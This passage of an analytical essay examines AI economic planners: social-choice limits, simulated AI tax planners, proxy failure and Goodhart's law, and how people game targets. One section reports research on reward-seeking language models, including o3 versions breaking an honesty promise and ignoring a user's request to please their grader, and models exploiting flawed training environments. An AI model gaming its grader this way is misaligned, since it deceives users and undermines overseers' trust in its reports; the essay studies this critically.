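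The way out is to use richer information than rankings. Suppose the planner somehow knows how much each option would do for each person, on a scale that means the same for everyone:

| | Hospital | Railway | Tax cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Cleo | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 11 |

The rankings are the same as before, but now the hospital wins, mainly because Ana needs it so badly. If Ben instead feels everything three times as strongly as his numbers suggest, the railway wins with 22, against 21 for the tax cut and 15 for the hospital. Nothing Ben does would show which numbers are right, because tripling them all would not change his choices. Sen showed in 1970 that a planner who knows how strong each person's preferences are still cannot escape Arrow's result without also comparing one person's welfare with another's.

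W makes that comparison using income as the common scale. It treats $20,000 as equally useful to a person who needs a wheelchair and a carer and to a person who needs neither. A planner could adjust for these needs, but it would then have to put a number on how much they matter.

So Arrow's theorem shows that rankings alone can't give an AI planner a coherent objective function. To get one, somebody must add a judgment about how to compare people. Parliaments need such judgments too, but they can fund the hospital without stating how Ana's health compares with Ben's commute. Parson observes that handing decisions to an AI forces people to spell out trade-offs they could otherwise leave vague. This makes the planner's values easier to inspect, but it may also make agreement harder, since people who support the same hospital for different reasons would have to agree on a number.

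### Four numbers for voters to set

Parson suggests that democratic institutions could supply the missing judgments by setting just four parameters. Personal assistants would measure each person's welfare, and Max would use those parameters to add up the results.

One parameter is aversion to inequality, which plays the same role as e. Another is the weight on the future, usually expressed as a discount rate. At 1 percent a year, a benefit of $1,000 a century from now is worth about $370 today, and at 5 percent it is worth less than $8, so the choice of rate could determine whether Max builds sea walls. A third parameter is aversion to risk. A coin toss between an income of 10 and an income of 40 gives 25 on average, but if Max applied the logarithm to risks, the toss would be worth only as much as a guaranteed 20. The last parameter weighs material consumption against everything else that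 makes life good, such as a healthy environment. Parson expects it to be the main control on the size of the economy, because once machines do most of the work, environmental limits will probably constrain production before people's wish for free time does.

A legislature could write the four values into law and revise them from time to time, candidates could campaign on them, or juries of randomly chosen citizens could set them. The proposal is attractive because voters now choose between parties that bundle hundreds of policies together, and few ever vote on how much the future should count.

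Parson concludes that defining social welfare might be much less difficult than people widely assume, but advises readers to be skeptical of that conclusion because the stakes are so high. The advice seems sound. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority voting has a stable winner if voters have to settle only one number and each likes a value less the further it is from their favourite. The winner is the middle voter's favourite. With four numbers at once, that guarantee disappears. For almost any package there may be another that a majority prefers, so the circle that trapped Ana, Ben and Cleo can return. Voting on each number separately would produce an answer, but most voters might prefer a different package.

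The fourth parameter also covers too many different things. It includes clean rivers, quiet streets and the survival of a local language, and voters who raised it would not be choosing which of these they got. Max would have to decide that from its models of individual welfare, so most of the difficult judgments would be made inside the personal assistants, where no election could change them. Parson adds that many people would love to quietly influence the technical steps between the four numbers and the actual prices.

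### What simulated planners have maximized

Researchers have given AI planners objective functions and let them run small economies, nearly all simulated. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built a world in which four or ten software agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Each agent learns to maximize a utility that rises with its money, at a diminishing rate, and falls with the work it does. A planner sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. The planner also learns by trial and error, while the agents adapt to its taxes.

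Zheng and colleagues tried two objectives. In some runs the planner maximized the agents' average utility, with each agent weighted by the inverse of its pre-tax income, so that an agent earning 10 counted four times as much as one earning 40. In others it maximized equality multiplied by productivity. They compared the planner mainly with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from how much people's earnings respond to tax. With four agents, the AI planner beat the Saez taxes by over 8 percent on weighted utility and by over 12 percent on equality times productivity. With ten agents the margins were 2 percent and 8.6 percent.

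The other results also depend heavily on the choice of objective. The Saez taxes always scored higher than a simplified version of the US tax schedule on weighted utility, but when the same two sets of taxes were compared on equality times productivity, the US schedule often scored higher. With ten agents, the AI planner also produced different tax schedules for its two objectives. Zheng and colleagues warn that none of this is ready for use as real policy.

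Multiplying equality by productivity as a compromise between the two has odd consequences. With two people, a simple measure of equality is one minus the ratio of their income gap to their total income. Policy A, with incomes of 10 and 40, then scores 0.4 × 50 = 20, and policy B, with 20 and 22, scores 40. But incomes of 20 and 1,000 also score 40, because for two people the product always equals twice the lower income. The score gives no value to the second person's extra 978, even though the planner could tax some of it to help the first.

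Later simulated planners use the same two objectives. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) treats equality times productivity as an indicator of overall social welfare. *TaxAgent* (2025) tests a planner built on a large language model. It reports that this planner had the best social outcome of four tax systems, including the Saez taxes, because it raised equality without losing much productivity.

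*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) also used a language model as the planner and gave it inverse-income weights. Its society had 100 simulated workers, each with a job and opinions based partly on US census data. In one version, a worker's utility also drops if the language model playing that worker reports dissatisfaction with the taxes. One simulated entrepreneur earning about $180,000 found government spending inefficient but reported being satisfied, because it kept 68 cents of the next dollar it earned. In this version, the planner's taxes scored 93 percent higher than the actual US brackets, and a Saez-style schedule, which the researchers found by adjusting the planner's rates, scored 114 percent higher.

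The weights in this objective can make the score rise when someone becomes worse off. A worker who earns 40 and has a utility of 8 adds 8/40 = 0.2 to the total. If a new tax discourages her so much that she earns 20 and her utility falls to 6, she adds 6/20 = 0.3. The score has gone up, although she is worse off and nobody else need be better off. Karten and colleagues don't report that their planner exploited this, but an objective that can improve when one person loses and nobody gains is a poor definition of welfare.

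The percentages also mean less than they seem to. Under the logarithmic version of W, moving from policy A to policy B raises the total by 1.6 percent if incomes are in thousands of dollars, but by only 0.5 percent if the same incomes are in dollars. The policies rank the same either way. Welfare numbers like these have no natural zero, so we can't tell which planner did more good by comparing an 8 percent gain in one simulation with a 93 percent gain in another.

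Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic experiment in *Economic World Model*. They trained simulated households on US spending surveys, fitted the wider economy to national statistics, and let a language model test tax and pension policies in the simulation before choosing one. They compared its results with those of the same language model pursuing the same goal without the simulation.

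| What the planner had to maximize | Change in the target | Change in hours worked | Change in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, through taxes | +8.9% | +13.3% | +8.9% |
| Social welfare, through taxes | +34.4% | −12.4% | −11.1% |
| The pension fund, through pension rules | +87.1% | −3.4% | −2.5% |

When its goal was GDP, the planner generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes, and people worked more. A welfare goal led to higher, more progressive taxes and less work. When the goal was to build up the pension fund, the planner raised the average contribution rate from 9.4 to 17.5 percent. It did well by its target each time, so a government that looked only at the target would have called all three results a success. But the simulated households would have led quite different lives depending on which goal the planner was given.

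### Letting people vote on the result

Another approach is to leave welfare undefined and reward the planner for winning votes. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tried this with people playing for real money. In each round, four players received coins, and in most groups one player received more than the rest. They chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent, and a scheme then divided the fund among them. The researchers trained an AI to design the scheme that would win the most votes, using simulated players that imitated how people played and voted. New groups of people then tried the AI's scheme and a rival, and voted on which to play again.

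The AI's scheme won 66 percent of the votes against equal shares, 61 percent against paying people in proportion to what they put in, and 54.5 percent against paying them according to the fraction of their coins they put in. It also won 63 percent against human referees who had trained for about an hour. It broadly rewarded people for the fraction they gave, which helped those who started with little, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half of their coins. When people's starting coins were most unequal, it did no better than the strongest rival.

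Voting lets people judge a scheme after living under it, and researchers don't need to decide in advance what fairness is. But a vote doesn't record how much the losers lose. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and say their results don't support "AI government". Karten and colleagues saw this happen among three simulated workers who elected their own tax planner. Two of them kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25 percent worse off. In their simulated society of 100, power changed hands almost every year, and welfare rose or fell depending on how good the winner's taxes were.

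Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) followed up the voting study with *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, in which the planner maximised the total amount players took home instead of votes. The planner handed out resources from a shared pool, and players decided how much to give back so that the pool could recover. Equal shares usually led to collapse, because people kept what they received. Sharing in proportion to past contributions kept more games going, but it drove some players out, and no game finished with all four still active. The AI temporarily gave less to players who gave nothing back, then let them in again. Its groups took home about 150 percent more than groups under the best simple rule, with much less inequality, although it was not trained to reduce inequality.

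The researchers then studied the AI's policy and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. The rule produced about the same earnings and was more popular with the players. Maximizing total earnings would have given no reason to choose it over the AI's policy. Perhaps people like to know why they are getting less than their neighbour, which an objective function containing only money does not measure. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) also turns a learned planner's policy into readable rules, though only with simulated players.

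### A planner that won every test

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) presents a June 2026 benchmark that compares a planner directly with markets and uses a much longer list of goods. The paper also criticizes the benchmark at length. The benchmark generates artificial economies with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner receives an estimate of demand that is about 3 percent off, uses a table of which industries supply which others to calculate how much each should make, and holds extra reserves of essential goods. In the market, firms respond to prices that rise when goods run short. A "meta-market" adds smoother prices and more hedging against shortages.

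A separate program, the judge, then scores each economy on eleven kinds of loss: unmet demand for essentials, unmet demand overall, inequality between groups, poor quality, corruption, rights violations, logistics failures, lack of innovation, environmental damage, unstable prices and administrative cost. It multiplies each loss by a weight and adds up the results, so a lower total is better. Because people disagree about the weights, the benchmark draws 25 sets of them at random, tending to give more weight to essentials and rights.

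| Average loss | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training worlds | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Five holdout worlds | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| 100 further worlds | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |

The planner won in every world. In the training and holdout worlds, it also beat the meta-market under every set of weights. Fernández Salguero then searched for combinations of cyberattacks, corruption, bad data and other troubles that would make the planner lose. The search found none, though it ran for only eighteen steps in each of five types of world. The planner came closest to losing in a supply crunch, where its loss reached 96 percent of the meta-market's under one set of weights. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left about 8 percent of essential demand unmet, compared with 78 percent for the market and 67 percent for the meta-market.

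Much of this success comes from the way the contest is set up. The planner has a rule that raises the supply of essentials to at least 94 percent of demand whenever capacity allows, and unmet essential demand is one of the judge's most important measures. The simulated market has no such rule, though real market economies have strategic reserves and emergency purchasing. The program also assigns the 140 firms to the 150 sectors at random. In a typical world 61 sectors have no firm, and no firm may enter them however high the price goes, while the planner can supply every sector. The planner also receives an average of the local information that Hayek thought no central planner could collect.

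The market may have one advantage, since its firms don't have to buy the inputs they use. But the holdout worlds, which should test the planner on something new, are mostly of the same types as the training worlds. Running 100 more worlds from the same generator can't correct a bias they all share. Fernández Salguero concludes that the benchmark shows how to organize such a comparison but doesn't show that planning is better.

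The program sets the planner's score for rights violations to zero. This is the most important detail for the claim that a high-scoring society could still be undesirable. The program doesn't check whether the planner spied on anyone, forced anyone to work or refused anyone an appeal, because nothing in the simulation represents those events. The search for the planner's weaknesses penalised rights violations heavily but could never find any. Anyone who saw only the final scores would conclude that the planner had a perfect record on rights.

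Even if violations were measured properly, a planner that violated every right could still beat the meta-market. Suppose rights had a weight of 0.12 and this planner scored a loss of 1 on them. Its average loss in the training worlds would rise from 0.10 to 0.22, still below the meta-market's 0.27. For people who think of rights as limits, Fernández Salguero suggests rejecting every outcome that violates them and comparing only the rest on welfare.

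## How maximising a partial measure can make things worse

Fernández Salguero's simulation included no rights for the planner to violate, but a planner running a real economy could raise its score a good deal by violating people's rights. Much of what the score leaves out takes up land, money or time that could be used to raise it. For example, a village green could be used for a clinic, and a nurse could work a paid shift instead of spending the evening at a council meeting.

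In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled what happens when a machine keeps making exchanges like these. They showed that proxy failure, in which raising a proxy further lowers what it stood for, can happen even when every measurement is accurate and nobody cheats.

### What happens to the things the score leaves out

The model describes the world as a list of n features, which are the things people care about. True utility rises with each of them. The machine's objective function includes only some of the features, and rises with each one it includes. Resources are finite, and increasing any feature uses more of them. Each feature also has a lower bound.

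Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the posts and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. True utility peaks at 20, with 5 of each. But well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers tell the machine to maximise revenue plus engagement. If no feature can fall below zero, the machine ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a true utility of 14.1. In the simulation, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops below where it started. The same thing happens whichever two features the designers choose.

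Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature the objective function leaves out will be at its lower bound.

Suppose a planner's objective function includes incomes but not quiet streets, and the planner settles on a state in which the streets could still be noisier. Making them slightly noisier wouldn't change the score, but it would free some resources, which the planner could use to raise incomes slightly and so increase the score. The state it settled on therefore did not maximise the score. The same argument applies to any feature missing from the objective function, until that feature can't be reduced any further.

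The argument that maximising a partial measure can make things worse assumes that every feature of a society uses up resources. But some valuable features improve the measured outcome enough to justify the resources they use. A free press, for example, exposes bad hospitals and so may raise life expectancy. A planner that cared only about life expectancy would have a reason to keep that kind of reporting, but not satire or theatre reviews.

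### Trading liberty for welfare

Driving a feature to its lower bound may still be worthwhile if people get enough in return. The philosopher Neth explores this in *Against Proxy Optimization*, using a version of the model with just two features, happiness and beauty. For an AI planner, these could be measured welfare, x, and liberty, y, although those labels are not Neth's.

True value is x + y, and neither can fall below zero. The resource limit is

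2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

so each extra unit of either good costs twice as much as the one before. The best society has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Now suppose that people start with 3 of each, which uses 16 of the 20 units of resources, and that the planner maximises x alone. It might proceed like this:

| | Measured welfare (x) | Liberty (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
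| The planner uses the spare resources | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| It cuts liberty to 2 | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| It cuts liberty to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| It cuts liberty to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The planner takes each step because it raises measured welfare. The first step is a real improvement, because nobody gives anything up. In the last step, people lose a whole unit of liberty and gain only 0.08 of welfare.

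A society that starts with 2 of each has a total of 4. The planner leads it to the same final state, which has a total of 4.25, so people end up slightly better off than before. Whether maximising the proxy does harm overall therefore depends on where people start. A government with a poor and unfree population could gain more from such a planner than a comfortable democracy would.

Even the poorer society might do much better on its way to the final state, though. It could pass through the point with 4 of welfare and 2 of liberty, which is worth 6, and then lose most of what it had gained. An official who compared only the start with the end would count this as a modest success.

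The result also depends on how bad the lower bound is. If liberty could fall to −5, the planner would finish with a total of about −0.7, and both societies would be worse off than when they started. So it matters a great deal whether "no liberty" means the planner chooses people's flats or sends them to labour camps.

### When the loss is bigger than the gain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a general condition that would guarantee harm and arrived at one called compactness. Loosely, it means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. When this holds, and a feature missing from the objective function can fall low enough, maximising that function eventually drives true utility below any given level.

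Neth thinks this condition is both too weak and too strong. The society that started with 2 of each satisfies it but still ends up better off, because liberty can't go below zero. Compactness also rules out any theory on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though maximising a proxy could do harm in a world with such a limit.

Neth proposes two replacements. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if the best possible society would have more than the minimum of at least one thing that the proxy leaves out. Maximising the proxy then can't produce the best society. This is true in the two-good example, but it is a modest criticism of a planner, since no existing government has produced the best possible society either.

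The Actual Balance condition compares the planner's results with the present. It holds if people now have more than the minimum of some missing feature, and if every achievable society with the minimum of that feature would be worse than today's. The planner will then eventually make things worse than they were before it started. The society with 3 of each meets the condition, because the best it could do without liberty is 4.25, but the society with 2 of each does not.

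Actual Balance seems the right test for an AI planner. It requires people only to rank societies, not to put a number on liberty, which would be as hard as the other judgments that go into a social welfare function. For instance, they might judge that no achievable level of health and income would make a society with no liberty better than the one they live in. Many people would agree if they imagined forced labour, but fewer would if they imagined a planner that only chose their jobs and towns. A defender of planning can reject the condition, but must then accept that a sufficiently rich and healthy society with no liberty would be an improvement.

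Maximising a proxy can also be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, people can exchange two goods one for one, up to a total of 5, and a unit of the measured good is always worth two of the other. The best society then has only the measured good, which is also what maximising the proxy produces. This works because the exchange stays equally worthwhile however much people trade. Most real exchanges become less worthwhile as they continue, since a tenth hour of overtime usually adds less to a family's welfare than the first did, and takes away an evening that has become more valuable.

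The theorem also covers where the planner ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. A planner that adjusted a few taxes for ten years might never get past the first row or two of the table. Neth admits this limit, but thinks it would be "foolish to hope that we're all dead before we see proxy failure".

### Goodhart's law in three strengths

The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. It goes back to a remark about monetary policy that the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975. The law doesn't specify how bad the results will be, and they could range from a slightly less informative measure to disaster.

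Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, separate these possibilities. They write a metric as the sum of the goal and an error:

M = G + ξ

Here M is the metric, G is what people actually want, and ξ is the gap between them. To represent optimisation, they consider only the cases where M is above some threshold, and then keep raising the threshold. If the metric continues to track the goal, and the goal rises to its maximum, the law doesn't apply. Otherwise there are three forms:

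- In the benign form, the metric tracks the goal less and less closely at high scores, but the goal still rises to its maximum.
- In the weak form, the goal gets stuck somewhere below its maximum.
- In the strong form, the goal falls to its minimum.

Which form applies depends partly on how heavy the "tails" of the goal and the error are, meaning how often each takes extreme values. Height has a light tail because nobody is three times as tall as the average adult, while wealth has a heavy tail because a few people are many thousands of times richer than average.

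Suppose a planner compares a million housing policies by how much each would probably raise the average answer to a satisfaction survey. The policies' true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the errors follow an independent bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. A policy that scores 10 points above the mean will, on average, really be 8 points above it. The planner overrates the policy it chooses, but that policy is still very good. This is the benign form, which Majka and El-Mhamdi find whenever both curves are bell-shaped and the true effects vary more than the errors.

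Now suppose a few of the policies move the unhappiest tenants out of the area the survey covers. These policies get enormous scores without making anyone happier, so the errors have a heavy tail. The policy with the highest score will almost certainly be one of them. In the weak form, moving neither helps nor harms the tenants, so the planner has picked an ordinary policy. In the strong form, the tenants hate being moved, so a policy that moves more of them scores higher and is also worse, and the planner will choose something close to the worst policy on the list.

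A heavy tail in the error therefore makes trouble likely when true effects have a light tail, but whether it takes the weak or the strong form depends on whether large errors come with bad outcomes. Large errors do come with bad outcomes in the example that Majka and El-Mhamdi use for the strong form. With one choice of numbers, doubling the threshold cuts the expected value of the goal to a quarter of what it was. Earlier work had assumed that the error was independent of the goal, which rules out such a link.

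The assumption of independence looks doubtful for an AI planner. In the two-good example, the metric is x and the true value is x + y, so the error is −y, which grows as liberty (y) shrinks. A statistician studying existing countries might miss this danger if richer countries also tended to be freer, because income would then look like a fair proxy for both. Neth points out that such correlations can vanish under optimisation, and that the theorem about missing features explains why. A planner that raises income by taking resources from liberty breaks the relationship that made income a good proxy.

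Nobody knows how heavy the tails are for a satisfaction score covering a whole economy. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for research on how common heavy tails are in practice. Until somebody does that research, the benign form of Goodhart's law remains possible, so the law does not prove that every target must fail.

### What AI systems learn from a score

The pattern in the table above, where true value rises and then falls, has also appeared in experiments on AI training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out many actions, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of action more common. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one AI model to stand in for people's real judgment, and trained other models to imitate its scores. They then optimised a language model to score highly with these imitations. The imitations' scores kept rising, while the original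 model's score rose and then fell.

The planner scenario assumes that the machine pursues the goal its designers wrote down, but later experiments cast doubt on this. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that training almost never achieves this exactly, however well the designers wrote the goal. The model may be too small to represent the ideal behaviour, its training data are only a sample of the world, and training stops before it finds the best solution. A system can therefore score well in training because it learned something that only coincided with the goal there. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded a game-playing system for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

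Getting a high score always involves pleasing the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models learn to do this. In the paper's terms, a model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to observe, because a model trying to please its grader acts the same as one trying to do what its developers intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

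The researchers got around this by training two copies of the same model on invented documents with opposite messages. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
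|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version was far more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial matters, such as whether to use double quotation marks. In one transcript, which the researchers picked for its clarity, a user asked for an odd number, but the model gave an even one because it had seen that the grader rewarded even numbers.

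These versions of o3 came from a training run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model that the public used. Some evidence also suggests that the pattern isn't universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

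The two models may differ in how varied their training was. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training grows more diverse, because working out what the grader rewards helps in every setting, unlike a trick that works in only one. If that is right, training an AI to plan an economy would make reward-seeking more likely, since the AI would need practice in everything from hospital staffing to freight. But neither the o3 experiment nor the Olmo one tested this explanation.

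Training can also spread habits that nobody rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. The equation relates a trait's spread to how strongly it is associated with reproductive success, whether or not it causes that success. In AI training, reward takes the place of reproduction. If the simulated policies that scored best also happened to give citizens the least information, a planner could pick up a habit of secrecy. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Designers could in principle use it to catch a bad habit while it was still spreading.

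A planner's formula might differ from what people value, and the machine might learn to pursue something other than the formula. If a statistics office graded it on life expectancy, it might learn to improve the office's figures instead of people's health. The two could look the same for years, so no one could tell from a good record which it had learned. People and firms also have reasons to distort the figures by which a planner judges them, which makes the formula a worse measure of what people value.

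### Would a more capable planner avoid the problem?

A defender of planning can reply, with some justification, that these problems arise from a crude planner with few targets, and that a better one would measure more. In the recommendation website example, maximising one feature gives a true utility of 10, maximising the sum of two gives 14.1, and maximising the sum of three gives 17.3, out of a possible 20. Neth's framework also offers a way to estimate the value of better measurement. In the two-good example, maximising welfare alone leaves society about 2.4 units of value below the best it could achieve, so finding out what people value would be worthwhile if doing so used up less value than that.

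The theorem still applies if even one feature is missing, and a missing feature becomes more dangerous as the machine becomes more capable. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider machines that pursue a fixed objective based only on outcomes, such as a score made of income and life expectancy. They prove that under certain conditions, virtually any such objective leads a sufficiently capable machine to catastrophe. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

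In these conditions, an incompetent AI is safe. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI that maintains the software for a power grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted, and the grid would run much as before. Only a very competent machine could find the rare and extreme states of the world that score highest on a slightly wrong objective. Their result concerns an extreme case, far from an ordinary planner that revises fertilizer taxes, but it undermines the hope that the problem will go away as planners improve. They also prove that limiting the machine's capability by the right amount produces outcomes that are actually good.

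An intelligent planner that understands what people meant won't necessarily act on it. Current language models can already work out that someone who asks for higher life expectancy doesn't want everyone confined to bed under medical supervision. But in the promise experiment, Højmark and colleagues found that the model sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and then did what it believed the grader rewarded.

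Designers could try to make "do what people meant" the goal. Neth doubts that this avoids the difficulty, because learning people's preferences is no easier than building a good proxy for them. The machine would have to learn from some record of what people said or chose, and a grader would have to judge whether it had learned correctly. OpenAI has reported large improvements in its models on scenarios that test whether they admit uncertainty and remain open to correction. This encouraging result suggests that developers can train for more than a narrow score. But a reward-seeking model could also do well on such tests if it worked out which behaviour scored well. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* gives some reason for caution.

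In that paper's experiments, language models were trained in four flawed environments, one of them built around a proxy metric. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

A planner could also leave alone whatever its score doesn't cover. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the missing features stay constant, and the formula values the others correctly, every rise in the score is a real improvement. In the two-good example, the planner would stop at the second row of the table, where people have 3.58 of welfare, all their original liberty and a total very close to the best possible. But somebody has to hold constant many things that nobody measures and that people may not have thought of.

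The most practical suggestion is to stop early. Neth calls one version "chill optimization". People write the best objective function they can and let the machine maximise it while they watch whether life is getting better or worse. If it gets worse, they stop the machine, write a better one and start again. They only have to notice whether true value is rising or falling, not measure it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a more ambitious version, in which people keep changing the formula to target whatever matters most at the time. When the society in the table has 4 of welfare and 2 of liberty, a small amount of resources does four times as much good if it goes to liberty instead of welfare, so people should tell the planner to pursue liberty for a while. This works only if the planner wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Neth objects that people must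 also be able to tell how much each feature matters, and that if they could measure that, they would hardly need proxies.

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance at what point optimisation will start to do harm, so developers need a firm limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. Chill optimisation doesn't require knowing that point, because people can stop after they have passed it. In the table, a society that noticed the first fall in true value and stopped would have lost only 0.58 from its peak, and would be no worse off than at the start.

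The planner would have to notice the harm in time, however. Some harms take decades to appear, such as the loss of a trade that parents stop teaching their children. Others are easy to blame on something else. If people become unhappier during a drought, the planner may be making things worse or keeping them from getting even worse. Neth still regards stopping early as a plausible remedy in public policy, and it probably would be one for a planner that changed one region at a time and could reverse its changes.

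Losing liberty is a particular problem because people use it to find out whether anything else is going wrong. They complain, compare their lives with those of people elsewhere, and publish figures that the government would prefer to ignore. A society that has fallen from 3 to 1 may therefore be less able to recognise the fall. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes the same danger in his account of a society run on proxies. If the planner acts faster than people can complain, they could reach the last row of the table while the official figures are still the best on record.

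## How people and AI agents game the targets they are set

Official figures can also look good because the people who supply them have reason to make them look good. A planner can't observe every hospital and factory directly, so it judges them by reported figures. Managers soon learn which figures it uses, and may then neglect unmeasured work or falsify their reports.

### A worker with two tasks

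People can neglect unmeasured work without being dishonest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with a model of a worker who divides her effort among several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure.

Suppose a night nurse spends m hours of her shift on work the planner can count, such as giving out medicines, and u hours on work it can't, such as calming frightened patients. The planner pays her

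pay = fixed wage + a × m

where a is the bonus for each measured hour. The shift is worth 50 × √(m × u) dollars to the patients, so it is worth nothing if she skips either kind of work. She is happy to work eight hours in total. Working more or less than that costs her 10 × (m + u − 8)² dollars' worth of effort or boredom.

| Bonus per measured hour | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Value to patients |
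|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | 4 | $200 |
| $1 | 8.05 | 0 | $0 |
| $20 | 9 | 0 | $0 |

With no bonus, the nurse doesn't mind how she divides her eight hours, so she divides them as the planner asks. With any bonus, she loses money for each hour she spends comforting patients, so she stops doing it. With the $20 bonus, she also works an extra hour. The planner records her output rising from 4 hours to 9, while the patients get nothing of value.

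This planner may place great value on helping frightened patients, unlike the planner in the theorem about missing features, which neglects what its score leaves out. But this planner has no way to reward the nurse for helping them. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in a case like this the best bonus is zero, even if the worker doesn't mind taking risks with her pay.

Most nurses would comfort a patient for nothing, of course. The result is so stark because the model treats an hour of one task as a perfect substitute for an hour of the other. In a more general version, if the planner measures the first task perfectly, the best bonus is

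a = (value of an extra measured hour) − d × (value of an unmeasured hour)

where d is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra measured hour displaces. If the two values are $30 and $40, and d is one half, the best bonus is $10. If d is 1, the answer is −$10, and the planner should discourage the measured work. But d can also be negative. A nurse who keeps good charts may find it easier to see why a patient is upset, and the planner should then pay more for charts than they are worth by themselves.

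Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend splitting jobs so that one worker earns a bonus for the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest for a fixed wage. That might suit a hospital pharmacy, where one person can pack the medicines and another can advise patients. It is less useful on the ward at night, when the nurse often calms a patient while giving out the medicines.

### Soviet quotas

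In the best-known story about Soviet planning, a nail factory with a quota in tonnes met it by making one enormous nail. The story comes from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made a similar complaint about real factories in 1959. He said they made chandeliers as heavy as they could because the plan counted chandeliers by weight.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) draws on the economists Alec Nove and Joseph Berliner to describe how Soviet managers gamed their targets. Neglect of quality was a constant complaint from Stalin's time to Gorbachev's. Managers also held back output because planners tended to base next year's target on this year's production, which economists call the ratchet effect. Nove wrote that a wise director fulfils the plan "105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

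Suppose a factory can make 125 tonnes a year, its first target is 100, and each later target equals the previous year's output. The director gets a bonus whenever she beats the target by at least 5 percent. If she makes 125 tonnes in the first year, she gets one bonus and can never earn another. If she makes 105 tonnes, and then about 110, 116 and 122, she gets four. Over those four years society loses about 47 tonnes that the factory could have made, while the planner sees steady growth and every target met.

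Planners could avoid the ratchet by giving every factory the same target, however much it had produced before. But then the best factories could let their output fall to the target without penalty.

Supervisors might have stopped some of this, but the same figures made them look good or bad, and they often knowingly allowed the gaming or encouraged it. Bevan and Hood call gaming endemic to the system, though they don't estimate how much harm it did. They also credit the Soviet target system with industrializing a backward economy and rebuilding it after the Second World War, so a country can evidently produce a great deal even while its managers game their targets.

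### English hospitals

Bevan and Hood's main subject is the English health service, which tried a milder version of the same approach. From 2001 the government gave each hospital trust a yearly star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which counted most. It published the ratings, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so they allow a rough comparison.

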